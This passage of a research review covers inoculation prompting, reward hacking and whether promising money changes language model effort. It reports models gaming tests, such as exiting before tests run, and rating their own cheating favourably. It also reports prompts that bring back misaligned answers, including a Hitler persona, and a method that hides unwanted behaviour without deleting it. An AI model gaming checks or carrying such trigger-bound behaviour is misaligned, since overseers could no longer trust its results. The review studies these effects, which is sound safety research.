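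| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |

Learning to cheat raised the score by 0.134 in the model that approved of cheating, about four times as much as in the original Llama. This also counts against surprise as a complete explanation. The documents made cheating come more easily, and nearly every run was cheating within 10 to 15 training steps, so learning to cheat should have been less surprising and changed the model less.

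Jose and Stastny suggest that Llama had already learned from ordinary text to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. They support this with another experiment, in which about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to judging acts by their outcomes, a link Llama had not strongly made before. After reading the documents and then learning to cheat, Llama justified acts by their outcomes much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Such documents can therefore shape what a model learns from later training, at least when they don't have to overcome an existing association.

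The content of the approving documents may also have mattered. A published sample praises systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it. Writing a program that quietly exits before the tests run doesn't clearly fit that description, so the model could have believed the documents and still considered its own cheating bad. However, the model rated its own cheating favourably, which is evidence against this explanation. Documents that described these exact cheats as acceptable would test the explanation better.

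The experiment covers one model and one set of problems, and the documents were a tiny amount of text compared with Llama's earlier training data. More or better documents might work. But the result is a warning against judging a model by its stated views, because Llama's statements about cheating and its behavior after learning to cheat changed in opposite directions.

### Prompts that bring the misconduct back

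Inoculation may tie the unwanted behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The models looked well behaved in ordinary tests, as Tan and colleagues had found. But harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The same instructions did not affect the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code.

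In another of their experiments, 90 training answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler without naming him. Models trained on them without inoculation gave his name as their own 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Dubiński and colleagues then inoculated models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. These models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when instructed "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

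This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has learned "I did it because I was told to", since someone who cheated because she had permission would not take a ban on cheating as permission. The models seem to have linked the behaviour partly to the instruction's wording, regardless of its meaning. But the effect varied a great deal between training runs, and with a different inoculating instruction, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction.

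The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on them. When they gave the trained model the inoculating instruction again, 11.6 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B. Jose and Stastny's good results for inoculation therefore don't rule out misconduct under prompts closer to the ones used in training.

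Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, point out that any user can type an English instruction. They tested a version of inoculation that mixes in examples of good behaviour. Where the comparison was informative, typing the instruction produced misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time. They then replaced the instruction with an invented word that the model had learned to associate with the bad behaviour, and deleted the word before release. Typing the English instruction now did so at most 8 per cent of the time. But an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could still recover part of the behaviour in two of three models, and the method failed to reduce flattery and harassment. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

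Some of the apparent benefit may also come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Africa and Holmes cite work by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt, because the model ties what it learns to that prompt. Several controls suggest that this is not the whole effect. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on writing C# code, worked much less well. Tan and colleagues found no protection from a sentence that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention the faults in the code. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, both groups of cheating models had trained under the same long description of the cheats, so the difference between them came from the added lines. Another group trained with a few neutral lines would make the comparison cleaner.

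A related method gives more evidence that the meaning of the added text matters. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, and a label in the prompt showed how easily the grader could be swayed. After training, they labelled the grader as impossible to sway, a setting the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without labels. Models trained with shuffled labels accepted 47.6 per cent, which shows that extra text alone did not help. The method failed in three of nine runs.

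The most direct evidence against inoculation in reinforcement learning comes from Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit. On average, their models were most misaligned when the prompt asked them to cheat. Commenters on the post noted that misalignment was rare in most of the tests and the error bars were wide, and someone replied, agreeing that this made the inoculation results hard to interpret. Inoculation cannot show much benefit when there is little misalignment to prevent. Africa and Holmes also cite a study by Wong and others in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Inoculation seems to work in some settings, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

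### Promising a model money

Unlike a reward in training, a promise of money in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model also receives no money, so the promise can only affect its output through what it has learned about how people write and act when offered money.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, and when choosing between two tasks they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did the tasks, at between 0.33 and 0.41. This is weak evidence that motivation improves performance, because some of the tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, were ones no model could do well. A model may both rate such a task low and do it badly because the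 task is infeasible.

Nahum and colleagues then added sentences to the tasks. One promised $1,000 for success, and others offered encouragement, threatened punishment or called the task pointless. The promise raised the models' stated motivation and made them more likely to choose the task. But neither money nor encouragement reliably improved their work, and the effects differed from model to model. A threat to take money away worked better than a promise of money for four of the five models.

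Discouraging sentences consistently reduced effort and quality. One told the model that "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, so the drop may reflect obedience more than a loss of motivation.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and others said there would be no payment. Each model did each task 20 times under each prompt.

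| Prompt | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 68.1% correct | 68.6% correct |
| Told to act as a human participant | 68.6% correct | 68.6% correct |

The models got 68.5 per cent of answers right when the prompt did not mention payment. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so an average effect of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up. The models got at least 90 per cent right on four easy tasks, but had plenty of room to improve on counting zeros, Sudoku and copying strings of symbols.

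Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, because each request sets off a fixed process. That seems too strong, since many recent models write out reasoning before they answer and can vary how much they write. Nahum and colleagues found that the threat of losing money consistently led to longer answers. Belotti and colleagues also limited each response to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and marked longer responses wrong, so a model that reasoned for longer because of the money could have lost marks.

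The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Neither found that promised money reliably improves performance. Only Nahum and colleagues measured stated motivation and choice, and they found effects there. Their tasks were also more open-ended, and another language model graded the answers for qualities such as effort and creativity, while Belotti and colleagues counted only exact answers.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, reports a similar difference between words and results. In 240 runs with two models, persuasive wording had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 per cent, at nearly five times the cost. Su argues that an incentive has to be something an agent can use, and rejects any claim that such systems have needs or feelings. But extra computing resources also help with the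 task directly, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were responding to an incentive.

Neither Nahum and colleagues nor Belotti and colleagues fully tested crowding out. Belotti and colleagues saw no net fall in performance while the money was on offer, though their design could have detected one like that found by Gneezy and Rustichini when they offered students a tenth of a shekel per answer. But Belotti and colleagues tried only one rate of pay, and their design could not reveal a loss of some other motive if the promise of money offset it or if it appeared only after the promise ended. Nahum and colleagues asked models how motivated they would be to do a similar task again, which is closer to the free-choice measure, but they did not withdraw the reward and observe what the models chose to do.

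A model usually carries nothing from one conversation to the next, so researchers would have to test the effect of withdrawing a reward within a single conversation or through training. Inoculation prompting suggests how to do it through training. Researchers could train copies of a model on the same set of answers, all more helpful than the model would usually give. One copy's training prompts would all promise payment for that help, and another's would all contain an unrelated promise of the same length. If the first copy later helped less than the second without a mention of payment, the result would look like overjustification. To tell whether the payment mattered as a reason for helping or only made the answers less surprising, researchers would need a third copy, trained with prompts that made the answers just as likely but gave no reason for them.
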